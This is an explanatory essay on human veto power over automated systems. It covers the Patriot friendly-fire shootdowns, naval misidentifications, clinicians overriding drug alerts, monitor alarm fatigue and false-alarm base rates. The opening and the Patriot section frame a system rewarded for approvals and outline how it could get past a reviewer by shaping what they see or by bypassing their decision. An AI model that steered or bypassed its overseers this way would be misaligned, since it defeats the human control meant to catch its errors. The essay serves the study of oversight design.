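# Does a human veto stay meaningful when the automated system is rewarded for getting around it?

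## What did air defense crews' power to stop a launch amount to?

Some automated systems may act only if a person approves, and others act unless a person stops them. In both arrangements the person holds a human veto, the power to stop an action that the system proposes or has begun. That power may decide very little if the person is busy and nearly every request is harmless. It comes under more strain when developers reward the system for each yes, by training it to raise a score that goes up with approvals.

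Air defense crews held a veto of this kind long before anyone trained software that way. Patriot is the US Army's ground-based missile system for shooting down aircraft and incoming missiles. Its crews have been able to stop what the computer proposes since the Army fielded it in 1984. They still destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003. Much of the inside story comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, warned the Army about its automation in 1992, and worked on the human-factors inquiry that followed the losses. The Army did not follow his advice, which may affect how he assigns blame in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017).

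### Patriot's two modes

When a Patriot battery's radar detects an object, software classifies it as an aircraft, cruise missile, ballistic missile or another type, and the crew in the control station adds information from outside sources. The crew's power over the launch depends on the mode selected. In semi-automatic mode, the system will not fire until an operator authorizes the shot. This is an approval gate, a point at which the system must wait for a person's yes before it acts. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it in time, so the crew has only a time-limited veto. In both modes, the crew can still abort the missile in flight.

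*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores its operator. At level five the computer acts only if the operator approves, and at level six it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. If a crew does nothing because it is distracted or unsure, the system holds fire at level five but launches a missile at level six.

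An engineer at Patriot's prime contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the automatic mode's firing logic from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone authorized it to fight, the computer ran the battle, which Hawley thinks was reasonable for such a war. Patriot works much lower, in cluttered airspace that it shares with friendly aircraft. The base rate (the share of tracks that are real threats) is bound to be lower there, and misidentification is more likely.

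Early studies, some of them Hawley's, found the firing logic too "brittle" for that setting: it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. Operators had to handle those cases themselves, if they had the time and skill. But automatic mode gave them few ways to influence the computer's reasoning short of stopping it. When Patriot entered service, the Army's guidance was that units should not use automatic mode at all.

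The 1991 Gulf War ended that caution. Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, and engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and intricate for a person to approve each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft but no losses, and the Army came home confident. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper that applied existing research on people and automation to air defense and argued for care with automatic mode, but he could not persuade the officials who developed the system and its training. Over the following years, the Army reduced both the experience level of Patriot crews and their training.

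### The Tornado and the F/A-18

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border tracked a British Tornado jet. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. Such a missile would have been aimed at the battery, and the rules of engagement allowed the unit to fire in self-defense, so it fired and killed both men aboard the jet.

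New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reports that later inquiries found fault on all sides. The Tornado's transponder, which should answer a radar's electronic query with a friendly code, had not identified the aircraft. The Patriot crew apparently lacked sufficient training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shot. Because a missile would not have answered the query either, the lack of a reply gave the crew no reason to doubt the label on the screen. To refuse the engagement, they would have needed information from another source or training in questioning the classification, and they seem to have had too little of either.

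Commanders now wanted a second look before the system fired at anything. They left the batteries in automatic mode, rather than returning them to semi-automatic, and ordered the launchers into standby. The batteries could still track and classify targets, but they could not engage until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. In effect, the commanders had added an approval step before the old time-limited veto.

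Patriot shot down the US Navy F/A-18 under this arrangement. It had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The tactical director, the officer supervising the fire units from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, in which the system fires once it has a valid target and a ready launcher, so the first available launcher fired.

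The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by colliding with it. When the seeker switched on, there was no ballistic missile in its view, and it locked onto the F/A-18 that happened to be there. The pilot died. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain at the time that they had engaged an aircraft.

The standby order contributed to the accident even though it worked technically. A launcher on standby could not fire until a person acted, but the effect of that act depended on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, "bring your launchers to ready" would only have prepared the launchers, with the authorization to shoot still to come, while in automatic mode the same words authorized them to fire. The director had to remember which mode the subordinate units were in, and the ordinary meaning of "ready" misleadingly suggested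 that he was only ordering preparation.

Hawley leaves open whether the director never knew about the automatic engagement or forgot it under pressure. Better teaching could help an officer who never learned the rule, but one who forgets it needs a console that shows him, before he gives the order, that the order will launch a missile.

He could also have stopped the engagement after the launch, since crews can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board of inquiry thought he should have done so because enough evidence was available by then, and recommended that he receive a general officer reprimand, a formal censure. Hawley considers this unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias. He argues that in both shootdowns the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, in a command climate that encouraged it. The two judgments can be reconciled. The evidence may well have been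 there for someone looking for it, but the board seems to overlook that an officer who believes he has only made preparations has little reason to look for grounds to cancel a shot.

Patriot's software was not rewarded for firing or for getting a crew's consent, so the 2003 shootdowns are a useful baseline for systems that are rewarded for getting approval. Even so, they showed two ways such a system might get past the person holding the veto. It could steer that person's decision by shaping what they see, as the wrong label did in the Tornado case. Or it could bypass the person, by acting without their decision or making that decision ineffective. The F/A-18 case was closer to a bypass, because a person acted without deciding to fire.

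Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements in that war. This count includes only shots that took place, so it would leave out any mistaken engagement that a crew halted in time. We therefore can't conclude from it that crews caught none of the bad proposals.

### What the Army Research Laboratory found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory about vigilance. He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A team spent that summer and fall reading documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train and operate. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, record that Vane had been alarmed by operators who seemed not to take in what their displays showed and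 by an "absolute trust in automation."

That trust came as much from Army policy as from temperament. Before the war, Hawley writes, the Army's position was that crews should trust the system without question. His team identified unwarranted reliance on the automation as a major contributor to both losses. People tend to become too reliant on a system that has performed well for a long time, because they stop making checks that have never found anything, and the Army's position encouraged the same reliance.

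Training further weakened the crews' veto. Courses were short for a system as complex as Patriot, and they concentrated on getting soldiers certified to join the crew rotation. The Army's own board criticized the emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. A crew that ran the drill correctly counted as ready. Hawley objects that drilled operators become brittle in the same sense as the software. The case for keeping a person at the console is that the computer handles unusual situations badly. The Army was preparing soldiers for familiar ones, so they could pass every test and still add almost nothing when the veto mattered.

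Hawley and colleagues call the underlying problem a Catch-22. Designers automate a task because they think the machine does it better than a person, then leave a person to notice when the machine is wrong. Watching for rare failures is hard mental work that people do poorly over long periods. When something does go wrong, someone who has only been monitoring takes longer to detect it, and longer still to work out what is going on. Hawley interprets Vane's minute of panic as the crew scrambling to work that out.

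The 2006 work also offers a test for whether control is real. It defines "positive human control" as basing the decision to shoot or hold fire on conscious problem solving rather than automation bias, the habit of accepting the machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself. The F/A-18 launch fails this test because nobody consciously decided to fire at that moment. The Tornado launch probably fails it too, though that depends on how hard the crew questioned the label before firing.

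Hawley says that air defense systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for positive human control that no one had clearly defined. Developers and commanders would declare it satisfied when there was little more than "a warm body" at the control station. He concludes that an automated system in the hands of a badly trained crew is, for practical purposes, fully automated. He has also come to doubt whether anyone knows what adequate training for this kind of supervision would be.

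These findings come from an after-the-fact reconstruction of two accidents with no comparison group, so nobody can say how often a better-trained crew would have refused the same engagements. Hawley concedes that his field can predict the kinds of error well but their number and timing very poorly. The evidence on the kinds of error does not rest on hindsight alone. His 1992 paper predates the accidents by more than a decade, and a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Operational tests between the two wars had also produced some similar incidents. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, backed the laboratory's recommendations. It wanted Patriot moved toward a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, and crews trained on confusing scenarios with surprises they had not been briefed on.

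### Reforms, and a gate that moved upstairs

The quickest reform came from the Air Force, which controls the Army's Patriot units in operation. After the F/A-18 went down, it withdrew the units' authority to engage anything on their own, even in self-defense. From then on, a battery could fire only when the Air Force controlling authority specifically authorized it.

For a suspected aircraft, this rule is a real approval step, and it takes the decision away from a crew that may be looking at a single misleading label. For a ballistic missile, Hawley points out, there is often no time to ask. The rule then works as a standing refusal, and he says that it took Patriot "out of the fight." Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, so the fact that it shot down no more friendly aircraft is little evidence of the quality of anyone's judgment. By luck, as Hawley puts it, there were no further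 ballistic missiles to shoot at, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

Of the changes inside the Army, Hawley most values its admission that the system is not always right. The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. It put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and instructors began teaching soldiers how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. This teaching gives operators a way to check a classification they doubt, which the older drills had not.

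The reforms left much unchanged. The Army did not substantially lengthen the training and mostly added the new material to old courses. Its personnel system kept moving soldiers out of air battle jobs before they became truly proficient. In operational tests of new Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not been trained for. This is discouraging because the veto exists for those situations, and it suggests that the reforms did more to address past accidents than to prevent new ones.

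### When the human adds the error

USS Vincennes is the standard case against concluding from the Patriot story that the person should decide and the machine should wait. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, this American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that joins radar, computers and missiles. Aegis data correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and that its transponder was sending a civilian code.

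But the sailors reading those data told their captain that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and then that it was descending toward the ship. The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had performed as designed and that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a large part. Once the crew expected an attack, they interpreted what they saw to fit that expectation. The approval step worked as designed, since the captain had to give permission to fire, but he relied on false reports when he gave it. Unlike the crews in 2003, who accepted a machine's error, the Vincennes crew misinterpreted correct data.

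A more recent naval case falls between the two. On 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that the ship had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, and that Navy investigators judged the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent." *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that they also found rushed training and equipment failures dating from long before that night. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the sailors on watch did not clearly understand which of the ship's identification functions were working. The ship had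 also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed.

A human chose to fire there, but that didn't protect anyone. The captain had the authority to decide but wasn't getting the information he needed to use it well. The Tornado was shot down for a similar reason, although in that case the software supplied the wrong identification.

Hawley still thinks some situations clearly require highly automated air defense. The plainest is a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together. Their number and speed could overwhelm people who approve each shot or supervise too closely, and the defenders would then lose what they were trying to protect. Hawley treats this as the reverse of the 2003 error, because the operators trust the automation too little to give it the latitude the attack demands.

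Hawley and colleagues had made much the same argument in 2005, when they wrote that threats were approaching too fast for crews to engage them without automated support. They cited Patriot's successes in automatic mode in both wars against Iraq. The claim is shakier for 1991, because critics have long disputed how many Scuds Patriot stopped, a dispute Hawley stays out of. But the argument doesn't depend on that number. If a person needs longer to judge a track than the missile takes to arrive, requiring that judgment leaves the crew to either fire without it or not fire.

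So the value of a crew's veto depends on the attack. When there is one ambiguous track and a minute or two to decide, a skilled operator with access to outside information can help. During a salvo, the same operator may delay the defense. Hawley argues that trust has to be specific to the situation and that crews must learn from experience when to scrutinize the system and when to let it run. This is sensible advice, but it requires a long apprenticeship that he says the Army has not been willing to provide. Patriot's automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, which gave crews little room to act on such a distinction.

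### Kuwait, March 2026

Friendly aircraft were lost again on 2 March 2026, local time, when three US F-15E jets went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot the jets down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation.

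Official accounts have added little since. *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire and gives no cause. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), an Associated Press report of 6 December, still attributes their loss to Kuwaiti air defenses, without further detail.

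It is unclear even which weapon destroyed the F-15Es. A day after the losses, the military news site TWZ relayed a Wall Street Journal report that blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet, citing three people familiar with initial reports. TWZ said it could not confirm the claim, and the defense publisher Janes later described it as uncorroborated. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, mentions specialists whose study of images pointed to a missile from an F/A-18 in at least one of the losses. New Lines, writing within days of the incident, leaned toward a Kuwaiti Patriot battery but offered no evidence beyond what it called the general consensus. If a fighter pilot fired, the incident has no direct bearing on how ground crews supervise an automated launcher. If a Patriot fired, the first thing to establish would be its operating mode, which no official account has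 given.

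## Why do clinicians override most computer warnings?

Hospitals and clinics provide hundreds of thousands of small decisions to study, compared with only a handful of disasters in air defense, because prescribing software records the warnings it displays and what the clinician did next. But the roles are reversed. At a Patriot console, the computer proposes a launch and a person may stop it, whereas in a hospital, a clinician proposes a drug and the computer warns against it. An override is a clinician's decision to go ahead despite the warning.

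These records show what busy people do when a computer keeps interrupting them about mostly harmless orders and they can clear each message with a click or two. A reviewer, meaning the person who holds a veto over an automated system, is in much the same position at an approval gate, although the records can't directly measure how well people veto a machine's proposals.

### What happens when a warning fires

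Prescribing software checks each new order against the patient's record and a set of rules. A rule may concern two drugs that interact, a recorded allergy, a dose that weak kidneys can't clear, or a drug that older patients should avoid. If the order matches a rule, a message interrupts the clinician. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* says that a drug interaction message describes the interaction and its possible harm. The message often advises the clinician to monitor the patient, change a dose or stop a drug.

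The clinician can then cancel the order, change it or continue. Some systems require a reason for continuing, either picked from a menu or typed in. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many of the menu options refer to a later action, such as ordering a monitoring test, that the clinician must take separately after the warning closes. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons in the 23 studies that Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. They point out that nothing confirmed that the physicians knew of the danger or monitored the patient. A completed reason field is therefore weak evidence that anyone weighed the risk.

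The software also works from incomplete information. Switching a patient from one blood thinner to another can trigger a warning about taking both, because the old prescription is still on the list. If a patient once reacted to a tablet combining oxycodone and acetaminophen, any order for plain acetaminophen may trigger an allergy warning. A clinician who overrides such a warning usually knows something the rule doesn't take into account.

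### Override rates and why they vary

Clinicians override an estimated 79.8% of drug-interaction warnings, according to *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025). That pooled rate comes from a review of 44 studies, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier, smaller review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), pooled 16 articles and found a rate of 90%. The standard measure of disagreement between studies reached its maximum of 100% in that review, which means chance explains almost none of the spread. Because rates vary so much between studies, neither average is much of a guide to a particular hospital.

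Override rates depend partly on the type of warning. In one set of intensive care units in Poly and colleagues' review, clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney warnings but only 2.3% of warnings about drugs unsuitable for older patients. Override rates also depend on the setting. Another study in the review found that clinicians overrode 94% of drug-interaction warnings in an emergency department and 57% of the same kind of warning on general wards.

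The software can make a large difference to how often clinicians override warnings. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, compared a hospital's commercial system with its predecessor, which the hospital had built and tailored itself. The commercial system produced far more warnings, and clinicians overrode a larger share of them.

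### Many overrides are correct

An override rate doesn't show how many overrides were careless and how many were sound, so researchers have pharmacists or physicians judge a sample of overrides against the patients' charts. Karen Nanji and colleagues did this in two studies, both in Poly's review. In the first, clinicians treating outpatients received 157,483 warnings on about two million medication orders and overrode 82,889 of them, or 52.6%. About half of the 600 overrides that the team examined were appropriate. In the later study, of inpatients at a 793-bed hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate.

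The averages conceal large differences between types of warning:

| Type of warning | Appropriate overrides, outpatients | Appropriate overrides, inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 92% | 96.5% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% |
| Drug not on the approved list | 57% | 82.5% |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 62% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2.2% |

Clinicians were nearly always right to dismiss allergy warnings. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) studied more than 150,000 of these warnings at one health system and found that clinicians overrode about four in five. Independent reviewers agreed with over 96% of the overrides, and often the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction. But in Nanji's studies, clinicians who dismissed kidney warnings were usually wrong.

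Judgments of whether an override was appropriate also depend on who writes the criteria. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings in primary care and judged 68.2% appropriate. Nanji's outpatient figure for the same type of warning was 12%, although the two studies covered the same three years and shared several authors. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, which shows only that they applied their own criteria consistently. O'Sullivan and colleagues report inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90% across studies, and some of that range surely comes from differences in the criteria.

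Reviewers can agree with a larger share of overrides because the warnings have become worse. In the intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, reviewers agreed with 27% of overrides of kidney warnings between 2009 and 2011, when the hospital used its own system. They agreed with 87.5% in 2016 and 2017, when it used a commercial one. The new system warned about routine potassium and magnesium orders, which the old one had let through, and clinicians were right to ignore most of those warnings. The increase is therefore weak evidence that clinicians had become better at spotting dangerous orders.

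Clinicians often see warnings that don't matter. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, found that only 7.3% of 382 warnings were clinically relevant, in a sample drawn from the types that physicians often overrode. Someone who dismissed all 382 unread would have been right more than 90% of the time, but would have missed every relevant one. Severity labels don't necessarily help. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022) found that prescribers at a Belgian hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 interaction warnings in the "very severe" category. Pharmacists who checked overrides recommended a change in 3.2% of the cases they reviewed.

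### Harm after a wrong override

Five of the 23 studies in Poly's review examined injuries from medicines, and in all five, inappropriate overrides were associated with more injuries. The most detailed, the 2016–2017 study of the Boston intensive care units, recorded 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, counting only cases in which the patient received the drug. The comparison is more trustworthy because the people judging the injuries did not know which overrides their colleagues had marked as inappropriate.

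However, nearly all of these injuries were "possible" ones, such as delirium that the illness itself might have caused. Sicker patients are harder to prescribe for and more likely to deteriorate, and although the researchers adjusted for age, sex and organ failure, they can't have removed every such difference. Serious harm also seems rare in absolute terms. Wong, Amato and Seger (2017), in *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*, started from more than 47,000 overridden warnings and identified seven injuries in their sample, again more often after a mistaken override.

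Even if clinicians routinely dismiss useful warnings, the ones they heed might still help hospitals with warnings do somewhat better than hospitals without them, but there is little evidence of this. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight controlled studies, with 43,413 patients in total. Interaction warnings roughly doubled the odds that prescribers changed what they did, but produced no statistically significant fall in the harmful interactions they targeted. That estimate was too imprecise to exclude either a substantial benefit or some harm. These studies can't show whether clinicians are ignoring useful warnings or the warnings have little to offer.

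### Overload or learned irrelevance

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, a lasting fall in appropriate responses after many unhelpful warnings. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, describe two ways it might arise. Clinicians may be overloaded, with more information than they have the time or attention to sort. They may also become desensitized, learning from repeated exposure that a warning is safe to ignore and responding to it less each time it appears.

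They tested both with the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year about vaccines, screening and other recommended care, plus nearly 1,000 drug warnings. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, about 30% less for each additional reminder. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20 of every 100 reminders would be expected to accept 14 with one more per visit and about 10 with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

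The number of messages per visit mattered, but the number of patients or visits made no detectable difference, which suggests that sheer busyness isn't the main problem. Contrary to the overload account, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that a factor they couldn't measure, such as patients taking many medicines, explains this.

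The evidence for desensitization was weaker. If clinicians were becoming desensitized, they would accept a new reminder often at first and less often over time. Only one of the six new reminders with enough data followed that pattern. It was for the flu vaccine, and acceptance probably fell because many patients had already had the shot elsewhere by late in the season.

The test covered only six reminders, and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of messages a year, so they may have responded to the new reminders out of habits formed with the old ones. Ancker and colleagues also cite a 2012 trial by Embi and Leonard in which the response rate to notices about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

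After overriding a drug warning once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. This finding is harder to attribute to one explanation. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as a source of overload, since a clinician has to deal with each one before moving on. But clinicians who had learned that repeats are uninformative would also override them. Many may have done so because they had already considered the warning and nothing had changed, not because they were tired. Under either explanation, repeating a warning prompts little new judgment.

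Family doctors themselves put more emphasis on lack of time. In the nine studies that *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (2025) brings together, doctors welcomed reminders as reassurance that they had missed nothing important, but said short consultations left no time to engage with many of them. Some described doubting themselves after ignoring a reminder, which suggests they were not indifferent.

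### Nobody has agreed on how to measure alert fatigue

Most of this literature infers alert fatigue from the override rate, which is a poor measure of it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts, which measures the supposed cause of fatigue but doesn't show whether it had any effect. Only three of the 22 reported how many overrides were appropriate.

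Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. By this standard, an override rate that has always been high isn't evidence of fatigue, and neither is a rising rate if the additional warnings are worthless. They say the proposal still needs testing.

A person worn down by warnings should override all kinds at similar rates. Nanji's outpatient data don't show that, and neither do the data from the Boston intensive care units, where clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney warnings but only 2.3% of those about older patients. Those clinicians were distinguishing between types of warning. They may have misjudged which warnings to override, but that is a different problem from exhaustion, and cutting the number of warnings might not fix it.

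Surveys that ask clinicians whether they feel alert fatigue can miss those whom the warnings no longer influence. A hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* considered the local alerts ineffective and said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there."

### The opposite error

Clinicians also accept computer advice that is wrong, so their overrides don't necessarily show that they distrust computers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model,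 alongside ordinary medical references. Half the physicians saw recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1%. These averages include three cases in which both groups saw sound advice, so the gap in the other three was probably about twice as large. The trial was small, and it used written cases, so mistakes couldn't harm a patient. But physicians didn't have to open the recommendations, and they had recently learned to be wary of them. Because the researchers planted the errors, a more accurate model wouldn't change the trial's findings about the physicians, though it would give them fewer errors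 to miss.

The same clinician could easily dismiss a correct warning and accept a wrong diagnosis. A drug warning appears after the clinician has settled on a plan, so heeding it means reopening the decision, while a suggested diagnosis provides an answer before the clinician has decided. In both cases it is easier to go with the existing proposal, whether it came from the clinician or the computer.

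Experience reinforces both habits. People who have dismissed hundreds of warnings without incident expect the next one to be unfounded, and those who have received hundreds of good suggestions expect the next one to be sound. Both expectations are reasonable on average but wrong in unusual cases. Hawley described the same process among Patriot crews.

Clinicians' confidence in their own knowledge probably also affects how often they override warnings. In Ancker's data, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug warnings, although both groups accepted fewer than 1%. One explanation the researchers offer is that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology. A physician who overrules the computer on a familiar drug may therefore defer to it on an unfamiliar disease. This inference is partly conjecture, because the override studies and the diagnostic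 trial involved different clinicians doing different work.

In a hospital, the habit of dismissing warnings leads clinicians to override the computer, while the habit of trusting its recommendations leads them to follow it. When a person must approve an automated system's action, both habits would favor approval. The request is yet another interruption, and these have nearly always been harmless. The system recommending the action has also usually been right.

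## How do frequent false alarms change the way people respond?

A detector can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of dangerous cases but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 safe cases, so only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are true.

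The low base rate causes this. If one case in ten were dangerous, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be true. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that the share of true alarms is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict settings.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes a detector's sensitivity, which is how well it can tell dangerous cases from safe ones, from its threshold, which is how much evidence it needs before it sounds an alarm. In the standard version of the theory, the amount of evidence of danger follows one bell curve for safe cases and a second, higher up the scale, for dangerous cases. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The detector above has a sensitivity of about 3.3 and a threshold halfway between the peaks.

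Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more dangers. For half of the alarms to be true, the designer would have to raise the threshold until the detector flagged only about one safe case in 2,000. Unless the detector also got better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones, it would then miss half of the dangers.

The person who hears the alarm also has a threshold for responding. Before the alarm, the odds of danger are 1 to 999. An alarm is 19 times as likely in a dangerous case as in a safe one (95% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 19 to 999, or about 1 to 53. Someone with no other information should respond only if missing a danger would be at least 53 times as bad as responding needlessly. If one case in ten were dangerous, the odds after an alarm would be about 2 to 1 in favor of danger, and responding would usually make sense.

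When true cases are rare, a sensible person demands more evidence before responding to an alarm. They will then leave some true alarms unanswered, even though they are neither tired nor careless and can still tell danger from safety as well as before.

### Monitors in hospitals

By this reasoning, a nurse should answer nearly every alarm that might mean a dying patient, because an unnecessary walk down the corridor does far less harm than ignoring a real emergency. But each walk takes time from other patients, and the lost time adds up as the number of alarms grows.

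For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

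Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm disturbances against the stored recordings and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient with a weak heart signal accounted for 45% of the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the rest were too.

Many true alarms needed no treatment either. The monitors correctly detected 168 runs of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, not counting those in one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the 168 reached 30 seconds, when guidelines call for drug treatment. Those 12 occurred in six patients, five of whom died, so nurses could not safely ignore all ventricular tachycardia alarms.

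Some of the alarms came from thresholds that nobody had adjusted. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat averaged 211 alarms an hour over six days, partly because their heart rate hovered just above the default limit of 130. Drew and colleagues say the nurse could have raised the limit to 150.

Alarm counts in emergency departments are also high. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals, an average of one every 30 seconds at the two larger hospitals and one every two minutes at the rural one. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132 seconds. Responses to high-severity alarms slowed little under heavier loads, with an extra 128 alarms an hour associated with a one-second delay. For low-severity alarms, about five extra alarms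 an hour were associated with the same delay. Staff can confirm an alarm without examining the patient, so these times may overstate how well they were coping.

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Christopher Bonafide and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia measured whether nurses went to look when an alarm sounded. They put up to six cameras in the rooms of 40 children and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. In intensive care, only 12.9% of alarms about a child's condition called for any action, and on the general ward only 1% did.

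The researchers timed responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They then compared these times with the number of unhelpful alarms from the same child in the previous two hours:

| Unhelpful alarms in previous two hours | Modeled response time, intensive care | Modeled response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
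| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The observed median response time on the ward was slightly shorter after 80 or more unhelpful alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes), which the modeled times don't show. Many nurses still came promptly, but the slowest quarter of responses took almost an hour or longer after 80 or more alarms, compared with about 18 minutes or longer after fewer than 30.

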